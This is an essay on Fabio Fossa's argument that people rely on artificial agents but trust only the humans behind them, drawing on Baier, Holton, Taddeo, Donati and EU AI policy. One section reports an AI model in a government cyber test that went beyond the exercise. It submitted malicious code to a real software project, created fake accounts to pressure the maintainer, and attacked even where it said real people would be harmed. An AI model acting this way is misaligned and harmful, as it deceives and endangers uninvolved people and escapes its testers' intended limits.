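# Fabio Fossa on trust, reliance and artificial agency

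## Trust, reliance and the question Fossa asks

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. A passenger relies on a seat belt and may trust the driver. On the common view, the driver can betray the passenger, while the belt can only fail. Artificial agents make this distinction harder to apply. These are technological products, such as self-driving cars or recommendation algorithms, that carry out delegated tasks without step-by-step human direction and adapt to their surroundings. Like seat belts, they are artifacts designed for a purpose, but they do work that people used to hand to other people.

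Fabio Fossa is a philosopher at the Politecnico di Milano who writes on artificial agency and driving automation. In *«I Don't trust you, you faker!» On Trust, reliance, and artificial agency* (2019), he asks how far the notion of trust fits the relation between human and artificial agents. He argues that people directly rely on artificial agents but do not trust them, and that these agents indirectly mediate trust among users and the people who design, make, sell and deploy the technology.

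Fossa's paper appeared in the journal *Teoria* (volume 39, issue 1, pages 63 to 80), which devoted two issues to trust in 2019. The first issue was the more theoretical, as Neri (2019) explains in *The Prismatic Shape of Trust 2. Authors and Problems*, and the second turned to figures from the history of philosophy. Alongside Fossa's paper, the first issue included pieces on human relations such as Samek Lodovici's *Fiducia e virtù* (2019), which connects trust with the virtues and warns that pervasive controls tend to encourage the conduct they should prevent.

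### What trust adds to reliance

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of reliance from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. To rely on a person, an artifact or a natural process to do something is to act on the supposition that it will happen. This doesn't require believing that it will. According to Richard Holton, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, someone who relies on an event only needs to plan on its happening. A hiker who crosses an old bridge with misgivings is still relying on it.

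Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus some further element. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the classic illustration. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because the habits they counted on were not directed at them. Someone who trusts another person depends on that person's goodwill, and so becomes vulnerable to its limits. Baier's first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

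In another of her cases, somebody has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, and the customers have no choice but to go on buying there. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but they may rely on those shoppers' fear of the new security guards. They may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. So people can merely rely on one another, and the line between trust and reliance does not simply follow the line between people and things. Whether people can do more than rely on a thing is disputed.

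Katherine Hawley (2014) contrasts trusting a person with relying on a thing, in a passage that Donati (2024) quotes in full in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*. In her example, if I trust you with a precious glass vase and you carelessly break it, I may feel betrayed and angry, and I may demand an apology. If I instead rely on a shelf to hold the vase and the shelf collapses, the loss is the same and I may be upset, but it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed by the shelf or to ask it to apologise.

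This test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend the family car to a teenager who they half expect will misuse it, hoping to encourage more responsible behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry treats this "therapeutic trust" as a case in which betrayal is arguably out of place. Most writers accept the test for ordinary trust but disagree about what explains it.

### Trusting someone with a task

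People do say simply that Amina trusts Fatima, but philosophers more often study a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do C. In Donati's example, Amina trusts Fatima to drive her kids to school. General trust can differ from trust in a task. For example, a diner who has eaten badly at a restaurant may not trust it in general but may still trust it to cook one favourite dish.

Philosophers disagree about which form of trust is basic. Most choose the three-place form, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, but Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother with no task in mind. The dispute matters little for artificial agents, since delegating to them always involves some task.

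In Baier's own version, A trusts B with some valued thing C. She points out that this requires discretion, because B must judge what looking after C involves and where the job stops. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however great her goodwill. When A entrusts C to B, A leaves room for that kind of judgement and expects B to use it well.

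Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the one trusted. Zanotti and colleagues describe trustworthiness as deserving trust. It differs from reliability, which is performing as expected. In a definition that Donati quotes, Karen Jones calls a person trustworthy toward someone, within some domain, if she is competent in that domain and would treat the fact that the other is counting on her as a compelling reason to act accordingly. A good clock is competent at keeping time, but it cannot treat the fact that someone is counting on it as a reason to act.

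A person can also be reliable without being trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on trust describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He may be perfectly reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

### Epistemic and motivational accounts

Zanotti and colleagues sort theories of trust into two families. On an epistemic account, trust is a rational choice. A person decides whether to trust X with a task by estimating the probability that X will perform it and weighing the advantages and disadvantages of relying on X. On a motivational account, trust combines reliance with a factor that is not purely epistemic. Baier identifies this factor as the trusted person's goodwill, while other writers point to that person's interests or moral obligations. Evidence still counts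 on a motivational account, but a person assesses motives as well as skill. A man may be certain of his friend's goodwill and still refuse to let her rewire his house because he doubts her skill.

Defenders of epistemic accounts have trouble distinguishing trust from reliance. A laptop owner, for example, considers the battery's age, condition and last charging cycle to estimate whether it will last. On an epistemic account, one person comes to trust another in the same way. If trust is only acting on a good estimate, then the owner trusts the battery, and Hawley's shelf can be trusted in the same sense as the person who held the vase.

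A defender could accept this result, and ordinary speech even supports it, since people say they trust their bathroom scales. But the defender then needs another explanation of why a careless friend owes an apology and a flat battery doesn't. A prediction turned out false in both cases, so the false prediction can't explain why people resent only the friend. Some theorists in this family don't try to explain the resentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes "risk-assessment" theories, which hold that people trust whenever they judge the risk of relying on someone to be low. It notes that proponents of these theories don't try to separate trust from mere reliance.

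Motivational accounts also face counterexamples. Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. People also trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well. Holton therefore distinguished trust from reliance by the stance of the person who trusts, who treats the other as responsible for what they do and is ready to feel betrayed.

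Hawley distinguished trust from reliance by commitment. In her example, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work, and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but does not trust her, because she has made no commitment. If the two come to plan their lunches together and one day the colleague brings none, a feeling of betrayal starts to make sense. Neither Holton nor Hawley makes trust depend on a particular motive, so "motivational" is an imprecise label for the accounts opposed to epistemic ones, as Zanotti and colleagues admit. They place Fossa in the motivational camp, among those who argue that AI systems cannot be trustworthy because they lack the human features that trustworthiness requires.

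### E-trust, robotrust and the appearance of robots

By 2010 philosophers were calling trust in digital settings "e-trust", but they disagreed about whether it was really trust. Helen Nissenbaum had argued in 2001 that people online lack the physical contact and the moral and social pressure on which trust depends. Mariarosaria Taddeo defended e-trust, starting with cases that involve no people.

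Her reason, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), is that such cases are simpler. People decide to trust for economic, psychological and other reasons, and the weight of each changes with the circumstances. Artificial agents have no mental states or feelings, and their designers set either the criteria for their decisions or the rules by which they learn those criteria. An analyst can therefore know exactly why one agent selects another.

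In Taddeo's model, an agent that needs help with a goal first looks at a candidate's record. It calculates what fraction of the candidate's past actions toward similar goals succeeded and compares the result with a threshold. A candidate above the threshold counts as trustworthy only for that goal, since an agent that is good at collecting data on a user's purchases may be bad at protecting the same user's privacy.

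Taddeo then defines e-trust as a second-order property, meaning a property of a relation between agents rather than another relation between them. When a buyer A purchases a good g from a seller B, the purchase is a first-order relation, P(A, B, g). If A has rationally chosen B for its trustworthiness, the purchase takes less effort and commitment from A, who need not investigate or supervise B. This feature of the purchase is e-trust, which she writes as T(P(A, B, g)). She argues that if trust were instead a simple relation T(A, B), anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust that seller as a lawyer or an astronaut. The argument works against two-place trust, but it does not rule out the ordinary three-place relation, which already limits trust to a task.

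She also proposes a measure. Let x be the share of its resources that the trusting agent uses, where 0 is none and 1 is all, and let y be the level of e-trust:

y = (1 − 2x)³

An agent that uses none of its resources on supervision has e-trust of 1. The value falls steeply at first, to 0.125 when the agent uses a quarter of its resources. It reaches 0 at half and −1, which is complete distrust, when the agent uses all of them. Taddeo allows other odd powers for friendlier or less friendly surroundings.

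Taddeo extends the definition to people by leaving the criteria of trustworthiness open, so it covers both a careful customer who reads reviews of her bank and a gullible one who picks a bank at random. She takes it as a fact of daily life that people trust machines. Her examples include the Chicago police, who at the time used a camera network to recognise dangerous situations without anyone watching the screens.

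Taddeo's artificial agents fit the epistemic family closely, since a success ratio and a threshold amount to an estimate of performance. She mentions the risk that the trusted agent will "betray" the other, but in her model this can only mean that it fails to perform. By the standard of the Kant's neighbours example, she has described a careful kind of reliance. Her account does include the decision to stop supervising, which Goldberg's formula leaves out. She kept to this approach in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017), which includes delegation among the relations that trust modifies.

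Ugo Pagallo used another term, "robotrust", in 2010, which Fossa lists among the keywords of his 2019 paper, and Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf wrote "TRUST" in capitals in 2011. Fossa comments on all three expressions in a later paper, *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*. He takes them as signs that authors are uncomfortable borrowing a word from human life that they sense only partly fits machines. *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* (2010) had already contrasted the hypothesis that only reliance applies to artificial agents, partly because trust requires a human relation, with the hypothesis that trust may apply to them as well.

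In 2012 Mark Coeckelbergh wrote instead of "virtual trust" in robots, which Zanotti and colleagues describe as based on the robots' appearance of trustworthiness. On this view, how a robot appears to the people who deal with it matters more than what goes on inside it. This fits well with households that treat a humanoid robot as a trustworthy member of the family. In his later paper, Fossa objects to letting users' experience settle the matter, a tendency he finds at least partly in Coeckelbergh. If experience settled it, nobody could ask whether treating the robot this way is reasonable, or whether it is deceitful and dangerous.

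### Why delegation makes the question pressing

Donati compares a thermostat with an autonomous vehicle. Few people have wondered whether they trust their thermostat. Its sensor switches the heating on when the temperature drops, and a fault leaves the room uncomfortable. A vehicle that takes children to school has to choose a route and make split-second decisions in traffic, and a fault may kill someone.

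Amina gave Fatima this same job. When Amina gives it to a car instead, the children are just as precious, the road calls for just as much judgement, and Amina is still not there to watch. Since only the driver has changed, it is natural to suppose that if the first arrangement called for trust, the second does too. Fossa acknowledges the appeal of this view. Artificial agents, like humans, take an active part in the social organisation of work, so he finds it easy to see why trust "may seem to be required", in a sentence that Donati quotes.

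The vocabulary also encourages people to speak of trusting machines. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". By agents she meant things with wills, including firms and government bodies. A machine that engineers call an artificial agent fits both of her categories, machinery and agents.

Fossa's "may seem" matters because the similarity of two jobs does not show that those who do them are similar. Kant's neighbours could tell the time by him as well as by any clock, and they could have replaced him with a clock without losing anyone they trusted. Donati quotes another passage, in which Fossa observes that describing delegation to an artificial agent as trust implies that more is at stake than functional reliance. Fossa then asks, "What is this additional element?"

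## Why Fossa calls the direct relation reliance

According to Fossa, a person who takes on a task remains free to pursue something else, so whoever delegates to that person depends on how they use this freedom. Fossa thinks that artificial agents have no such freedom, so he sees nothing in them to trust.

### The argument in four steps

As Donati reports it, the argument runs like this:

1. Anyone who describes delegation to an artificial agent as trust implies that it involves something more than functional reliance.
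2. Between people, the additional element comes from the other person's freedom. People believe that human agents can make their own decisions and choose their own ends. The person who delegates therefore has moral expectations, and may hold the other to account, demand a justification and take offence at a betrayal.
3. Artificial agents have no such freedom. Designers build them for particular tasks and define their objectives, and their behaviour only imitates that of human agents.
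4. An artificial agent therefore cannot betray anyone. When it fails, it disappoints people by its performance, and their relation to it is one of reliance.

The following example is not Fossa's. Amina hires a driver to collect her daughter from school, but he does not turn up. The next week she sends a driverless car, which does not turn up either. Both times her daughter waits at the gate for an hour.

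Amina relied on the driver, and later on the car, because she acted on the supposition that each would come. If she says that she also trusted them, then by step 1 she must mean something more, and with the driver she can explain what. She will ask him why he did not come, and her opinion of him will depend on the answer. If a tyre burst, she will probably forgive him. If he accepted a better-paid trip to the airport, he put his own gain ahead of a job he had agreed to do, and by step 2 she has reason to feel betrayed.

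Suppose the car went to the airport too, because its software ranks trips by fare. Unlike the driver, it did not want the money. The company running the car decided that higher fares come first, and its engineers wrote that ranking into the software, as in step 3. Amina may be just as angry as she was with the driver. But when she asks why the car did not come, she can only get an explanation of how the software works. The car has no justification to offer and nothing to apologise for. By step 4, it has only failed to do what she expected.

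The argument depends on the view that the driver betrays Amina only if he could have kept his word but preferred something else. According to Donati, Fossa holds that artificial agents cannot choose independently between competing objectives, because they have no purposes of their own. Donati calls them "purpose-built artifacts", a phrase she takes from Bryson and Kime.

Zanotti and colleagues compress this argument and several similar ones into a syllogism. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations toward the person who trusts it. AI systems have none of these, so they cannot be trustworthy. The syllogism leaves out the choice of ends, which matters most in Fossa's argument, but it does make clear that such arguments don't imply that AI systems are untrustworthy. A person with ill will is untrustworthy, but calling an AI system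 either trustworthy or untrustworthy would be a category mistake, like ascribing colours to numbers. On this view, Amina can neither trust nor distrust the car, though she can find it unreliable.

### Imitation and the "faker" in the title

The "faker" in the title makes better sense as an imitator than as a deceiver, because a machine with no purposes of its own could not mean to deceive. Fossa develops the idea of imitation in his later paper on semantic extension. He observes that living things are the only existing models for something that works without supervision and adapts to its surroundings. Engineers who want a machine to work this way have to reproduce what living things do, so they design the resemblance into it.

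Fossa then distinguishes duplication from imitation. If artificial agents duplicated living ones, the same words and concepts would apply to both without adjustment, whereas an imitation resembles the original in some respects and differs in others that matter. He draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote of "operative images", copies that perform the function of an original whether or not they look like it. A driverless car is an operative image of a driver because it steers, brakes and chooses a route, but it does not reproduce the driver's agreement to collect Amina's daughter.

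Every imitation differs from its original in some way, but Fossa still has to show that artificial agents differ from people in being unable to choose ends.

### Whether artificial agents can choose ends

Being made for a purpose does not settle whether a thing can have purposes of its own. A couple may have a child to inherit the farm, and the child may still become a dentist. The hired driver also works toward an end that somebody else set, but unlike the car, he took on Amina's end himself and can give it up. So Fossa's premise has to concern what an artificial agent can do, regardless of why somebody built it.

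Put that way, the premise might be true of today's machines but false of later ones. In a 2023 paper, Zanotti and colleagues consider "full ethical agents", the philosopher James Moor's term for agents with consciousness, intentions and free will that can make ethical judgements and justify them. Such machines would arguably count as trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues call them a conjecture and set them aside because the debate about trustworthy AI concerns existing systems. That is a fair reason in a debate about regulation, but excluding future machines makes Fossa's conclusion depend on the state of the technology, unless he can show that no artifact could ever have ends of its own.

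An incident in July 2026 is harder to set aside, because it involved an existing system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, carry out cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

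AISI (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, sums up the behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty" and reports that Anthropic considered it severe.

It was unclear at first how the model had understood its situation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, and that its researchers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that when they replayed the scenario in simulation,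 the model frequently concluded in its written reasoning that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

Nobody had asked for the fake accounts, and AISI treats the episode as a failure of alignment, meaning the model did not reliably act as intended. Does behaviour that no designer intended count as choosing ends?

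The best case for saying yes starts from choosing between competing objectives, which Fossa thinks artificial agents cannot do. Mythos 5 went ahead with one way of finishing its task even though it could state a strong reason against doing so. If the hired driver had admitted that the girl would be left alone and had still driven to the airport, nobody would doubt that he had made a choice. No designer had decided that Mythos 5 should put its task ahead of the maintainer's interests, whereas the company had decided that Amina's car should put fares first.

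Describing such systems as having goals is also useful. A chess program's moves, for example, are easier to predict for someone who supposes that it wants to win. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, reports that an observer who attributes a goal to an agent halfway through a run can predict the second half far better than one who does not. It calls this adopting the "intentional stance", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The paper makes no claim about mental states, and says that it was often hard to tell, even from an agent's written reasoning, whether the agent had acted intentionally.

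The best reply on Fossa's behalf is that the testers set the end, retrieving the data, and that the deception was only a means to it. A means can serve somebody else's end even if no designer foresaw it. An unintended failure is also not necessarily a choice, just as a bridge does not choose to crack. The driver can choose an end in the sense that grounds moral expectations only if he can weigh Amina's claim on him and answer for having set it aside. The model could generate statements that its attack would harm people, but doing so often made no difference to whether it attacked. That may show only that its training never connected its statements about harm with its actions.

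This reply is not conclusive, because people also give bad reasons and act against what they say. But it is enough to show that we cannot infer from a system's unintended behaviour that it has ends of its own. The incident counts against the simpler claim that designers always define an artificial agent's objectives, at least if these include the intermediate aims that a system arrives at while it works. Fossa can keep his conclusion if he claims instead that nothing such a system pursues is its own aim in the way that the airport fare was the driver's. That claim is much harder to check. An engineer can find the rule about fares in the car's software, but a large model contains no comparable rule that would settle whether it has ends of its own.

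### Honesty and treating someone as a person

The word "dishonesty" raises a further difficulty, because honesty seems to be tied to trust. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) defines an act as honest toward someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. The act is dishonest insofar as it gives reasons for distrust.

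A person can therefore be dishonest without saying anything false. In a borrowed example, John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before.

On this account, honesty also depends on the activity and on the other person. Poker players expect one another to bluff, but stacking the deck is cheating. The paper does not discuss the July incident, but the comparison fits it well. A hacking exercise may permit tricks against a simulated network, as poker permits bluffing, but the maintainer of the software project had not joined any exercise. If the concept of honesty applies to the model at all, using the fake accounts was dishonest toward the maintainer, whatever the testers had allowed.

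The paper bears most directly on Fossa where it discusses whether the concept of honesty applies to a system. Nejati-Mehr and her co-authors hold that trusting or distrusting someone is one way of treating them as a person. By this they mean taking what the philosopher Peter Strawson called the "participant attitude", which involves reactions such as gratitude and a sense of betrayal. An alarm clock that fails to go off warrants frustration at most. They argue that, since honesty depends on trust, calling a system honest or dishonest makes sense only if it is appropriate to treat that system as a person.

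Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person, but they object to some combinations of views. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models asks for honesty and often discusses Claude as if it were a person, which is at least consistent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues also want their proposed "Scientist AI" to be honest, but they argue that it would be safe because it would be kept from having agency. Persons are agents, so a system without agency could be neither honest nor dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think Bengio's group should talk about the system's reliability instead, as one would with a calculator.

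All this supports Fossa's link between trust and a certain kind of agent, but it does not show that artificial agents are not of that kind. Fossa can also accept that the model was dishonest in some sense but deny that it betrayed anyone. AI researchers often call a system honest if it states only what it believes, and in this thinner sense a system is dishonest when its statements don't match its beliefs. Someone who uses the word in the fuller sense has already assumed that the model is an appropriate object of trust.

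The paper also describes a person who is a faker in the ordinary sense. Melanie helps her victim and speaks cooperatively because she plans to steal all the victim's money later. Each kind act, taken alone, gives the victim some reason to trust her, but as part of the plan it is a reason for distrust. There is no such plan behind the driverless car's punctual trips, and if it fails one afternoon, Amina will not discover that the earlier trips were a trick. The comparison is less reassuring about Mythos 5, which did create false identities to win somebody's acceptance.

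### Feeling betrayed and being betrayed

People often respond to machines as if they were dealing with a person. Sweeney (2022) argues in *Trusting social robots* that dealings with social robots involve a façade, or a kind of deception, which makes the robots easier to trust but also threatens to undermine that trust.

Systems that converse in ordinary language add to the problem. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that they can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy whether or not they are competent. Users may rely on errors that a system states confidently, and flattery may reinforce their agreement when they need correction. Emotional displays can also influence how people negotiate. Such signals can encourage people to delegate without giving them evidence that they should. If the driverless car greeted Amina's daughter by name and asked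 about her day, Amina might send it more readily, although she would have learned nothing about whether it would arrive.

*Should we Trust Social Robots?*, a 2025 paper, separates the user's attitude from the robot's properties. It holds that people can trust social robots even though the robots cannot be trustworthy. These claims are consistent because people can direct an attitude at something unsuited to it, as when a child confides in a doll.

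This is a problem for Fossa if he means that people only ever rely on artificial agents. Suppose Amina comes to think of the car as a considerate chauffeur, and feels betrayed when it leaves her daughter at the gate. Holton defines trust by the stance of the person who trusts, so on his account she did trust the car, and calling her attitude reliance would misdescribe it.

But Fossa's argument is about which attitude the car warrants. According to Donati, Fossa holds that people should not perceive an artificial agent's failure as a betrayal. Evidence that many people do would not refute him, just as many people's fear of harmless spiders does not show that the spiders are dangerous. A critic would have to show that feeling betrayed is appropriate.

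Fossa objects to letting users' experience settle such questions, and he quotes Alan Turing in support. Turing remarked in 1950 that if the meaning of "Can machines think?" depended on how people commonly use the words, one could look for the answer in a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. Fossa also worries that people who call machines "trustworthy" or use similar words for them will project onto them qualities such as the ability to care, and will then expect too much. Sweeney reaches the compatible practical conclusion that trust in social robots, unlike trust in people, has to rest on an independent judgement of the product's reliability. Amina should therefore judge the car by how often it arrives on time, not by how polite it seems.

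Donati thinks that "disappointment" understates some failures. If a driverless car swerves and runs over one pedestrian rather than another, she argues, nobody can equate this with a collapsing bookshelf or a malfunctioning thermostat. She is right that the harm is far graver, but a grave harm is not necessarily a betrayal, since a landmine can kill someone without betraying them. Donati anticipates this comparison and answers that an autonomous weapon, unlike a landmine, assesses the situation and decides whether to attack.

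That is a real difference, but the question is still whose ends guide the assessment. Donati herself writes that developers must embed ethical principles in the algorithms that make such decisions. If the car followed a rule about whom to spare, the pedestrian's family could demand a justification from the developers but could not sensibly demand one from the car.

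## How artificial agents carry trust between people

The pedestrian's family could turn to the developers because the developers had acted through the car. The second half of Fossa's thesis depends on this point. Fossa calls artificial agents "mediums of human actions", and he calls their role in carrying trust between users and the people behind the technology "social trust mediation".

A letter is a simpler medium than an artificial agent. Someone who receives a promise by letter relies on the post to deliver the letter but trusts the writer to keep the promise, and blames the writer if it is broken. An artificial agent, however, goes on acting after its makers release it, in situations they never saw. Users therefore mostly trust the makers to have prepared it properly. They expect that the makers tested it, described its limits honestly and built in no aims that work against the user,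 and that they will repair or withdraw it if it goes wrong. Fossa doesn't list these expectations in his abstract, but they fit his account of trust between people, since each concerns something the makers are free to do or not do.

Amina, for example, relies on the car to come and trusts the company to have told her the truth about how it assigns trips. If the company had promised to put school runs first, it betrayed her when the car left for the airport. If it had said openly that higher fares come first, she made a bad bargain, but the company didn't break a promise.

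A company can also be responsible for a failure without having betrayed anyone. Many legal systems make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even when nobody was careless.

### A file sent to the wrong person

In an invented case, an accounting firm gives its staff an AI assistant that writes and sends e-mails. A software vendor sells the assistant, which runs on another company's language model. An accountant tells the assistant to send a client's tax file to Martin, the client's lawyer, but it sends the file to a different Martin, who works for one of the client's competitors.

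| Party | What it undertook | How it could have broken trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | To tell the vendor about the model's known weaknesses | It knew that the model confuses people who share a name, and kept quiet |
| Vendor | To make the assistant ask before it sends files outside the firm | It removed this step because customers found it annoying, and told nobody |
| Accounting firm | To keep the client's file confidential | It ignored a warning not to use the assistant for client files |
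| Accountant | To follow the firm's rules on client files | She approved the message without looking at the address |

The assistant malfunctioned in all these versions because it did not do what the accountant wanted, but they differ in who broke trust with whom. Perhaps nobody did, if the model company disclosed the weakness, the vendor kept the confirmation step, and the accountant looked at two nearly identical addresses and missed the difference. The firm would still owe the client an explanation, and probably compensation, because it promised her confidentiality.

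The vendor can also betray the firm's trust when the assistant works perfectly. Suppose the assistant sends every file correctly for a year, but the vendor copies the files to train its next product, despite having promised not to copy them.

The client never used the assistant and may not know it exists. Fossa writes about trust between users and the people behind the technology, so his idea needs extending to people affected when someone else delegates. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car is in the same position.

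### Trustworthy AI in European policy

The phrase "trustworthy AI" seems to place trust in the technology. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of an independent expert group, say that such AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group set out seven requirements that AI systems should meet if they are to count as trustworthy:

- human agency and oversight
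- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Some critics object to describing machines with a word for a human quality. They include Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), and Thomas Metzinger, himself a member of the group.

A system can be accurate and resilient, but it cannot meet all the group's requirements by itself. Under transparency, the group also wants companies to be open about their business models, and under fairness it wants them to involve the people concerned throughout a system's life. Accountability includes audits of the design process and accessible redress for those harmed. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers and deployers use to assess themselves, so anyone who reads a favourable result has to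 trust the company that filled it in. The guidelines therefore place trust in people and processes as well as in the system, although the phrase mentions only the AI.

*On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2025) finds that the guidelines' seven requirements give more attention to tangible matters, such as robustness and data governance, than to the philosophical side of trust. But the paper lists diversity and non-discrimination as two separate requirements and omits accountability, which most directly concerns who must answer to whom. Because the guidelines do include accountability, they are closer to Fossa's view than the paper suggests.

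The European Union's AI Act likewise applies the word "trustworthy" to AI but places the duties on people and organisations. According to Article 1, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces in its current form, the law is meant to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The duties fall mainly on "providers", who develop a system and market it under their own name, and "deployers", who use it in their work. In the invented case, the vendor is a provider and the accounting firm is a deployer. The model company has duties too. EU-OSHA (2024) lists an annex on the technical documentation that makers of general-purpose models owe to companies building on them.

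Much of the law does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026 and kept the wording about trustworthy AI. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the law generally applies from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An assistant that sends office e-mail would probably not count as high-risk, so the firm's duties to its client would come mainly from its contract and from data protection law.

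The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a high-risk system complies if it conforms to an official European standard, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first such standard appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it applies to how a company works, which is where Fossa would look for trustworthiness.

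The word "uptake" in Article 1 is harder to reconcile with his view. Caltagirone and colleagues cite Johann Laux and his co-authors, who argue that the emphasis on trustworthiness is strategic, meant to get people to trust AI so that they will use it more. Fossa has no reason to object if uptake rises because providers and deployers have come to deserve trust. But a label that makes people feel they can trust a product, without showing whom they are trusting or for what, would encourage the confusion he warns against.

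### Which uses of "trustworthy" survive

On Fossa's view, a company, an engineer or a regulator can be trustworthy in the full sense, so "trustworthy AI" is acceptable as shorthand for AI whose makers and deployers deserve trust. When the phrase means only that a system performs as expected, he would replace it with "reliable AI". Donati quotes a Google Cloud document that promotes "reliable, robust, and trustworthy generative AI applications". On Fossa's view, "reliable" and "robust" can describe the applications, but "trustworthy" would have to describe Google and its customers.

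Software engineers have added new uses of "trust" that Fossa would call reliance. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) uses "delegated trust" for cases where a developer gives an agent responsibility for changing code or running tools, and says this requires stronger oversight. In "process trust", an agent repeatedly generates, tests and revises code, and trust depends on how reliable the agent is across these steps.

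"Propagated trust" involves other developers, tools or agents reusing code that an agent produced, after the original exchange has ended. A tool that reuses the code can only rely on it, but a developer may also trust the colleague who reviewed and approved it months earlier. The code then carries trust between two people, much as Fossa describes.

### Donati's objection

Donati accepts that it may be a mistake to treat autonomous systems as moral agents, but she thinks it equally wrong to treat them as inanimate objects. She argues that those who allow only reliance "declassify" our dealings with AI, as if using it were like using a shelf. A passenger in a driverless car expects both a safe trip and decisions that reflect society's values about life, fairness and harm, which nobody expects of an elevator. Donati suggests that trust comes in degrees, with artificial agents somewhere between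 people and inanimate objects. She admits that this is hard to define precisely and leaves the question open.

Her discussion of Fossa covers only the first half of his thesis. The second half answers much of the objection, because Fossa can agree that the relation has a moral side but hold that it is a relation with the developers, not the car.

But someone who puts a vase on a shelf relies on the shelf and also trusts the carpenter who made it, at least a little, to have used sound wood. If a driverless car mediates trust only as a shelf does, Fossa has not explained why the car seems so different, and Donati's complaint stands.

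He could answer by pointing to discretion, the room for judgement that Baier's babysitter abused. A carpenter decides how much weight a shelf will bear and leaves everything else to the buyer. The makers of a driverless car influence how closely it passes a cyclist, when it brakes for a dog and whose trip comes first. Amina would have left such matters to the driver. Now people she will never meet have settled many of them in advance, and she has to trust that they judged well. The more discretion a product shifts from its user to its makers, the more trust it carries. This gives a spectrum like Donati's, but it measures how much people entrust to the makers and deployers, and people don't trust the machine itself at any point on it.

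*Hybrid Trust Making Sense of Trustworthy AI* (2023), which cites Fossa, goes further than Donati. It argues that because people try to implement moral values in AI technologies, these technologies in a sense have moral obligations towards people, and trust in them can therefore be partly moral. This does not seem to follow. A speed limiter keeps a car within the speed limit, but the driver is still the one obliged to respect the limit.

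Fossa's view has more trouble with behaviour that nobody decided on. No engineer chose the fake accounts that Mythos 5 created in July 2026. The maintainer of the software project could still ask why the testers had given a model internet access with its safeguards off, because people made that decision. But if everyone involved had taken all reasonable care and the model had still deceived him, then on Fossa's view nobody would have betrayed him. His complaint would resemble that of someone hit by a falling tree that its owner had inspected the week before. That seems too weak a description of an attack that worked by deception. Donati's intermediate position fits this intuition better, but she does not say what the maintainer could demand of the model that he could not demand of its makers.

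### Trusting people one has never heard of

Users seldom know who is behind an artificial agent. The accounting firm's client has heard of neither the vendor nor the model company, so it is odd to say that she trusts them. Airline passengers trust mechanics they have never met, but they know that the mechanics exist and roughly what they are supposed to do.

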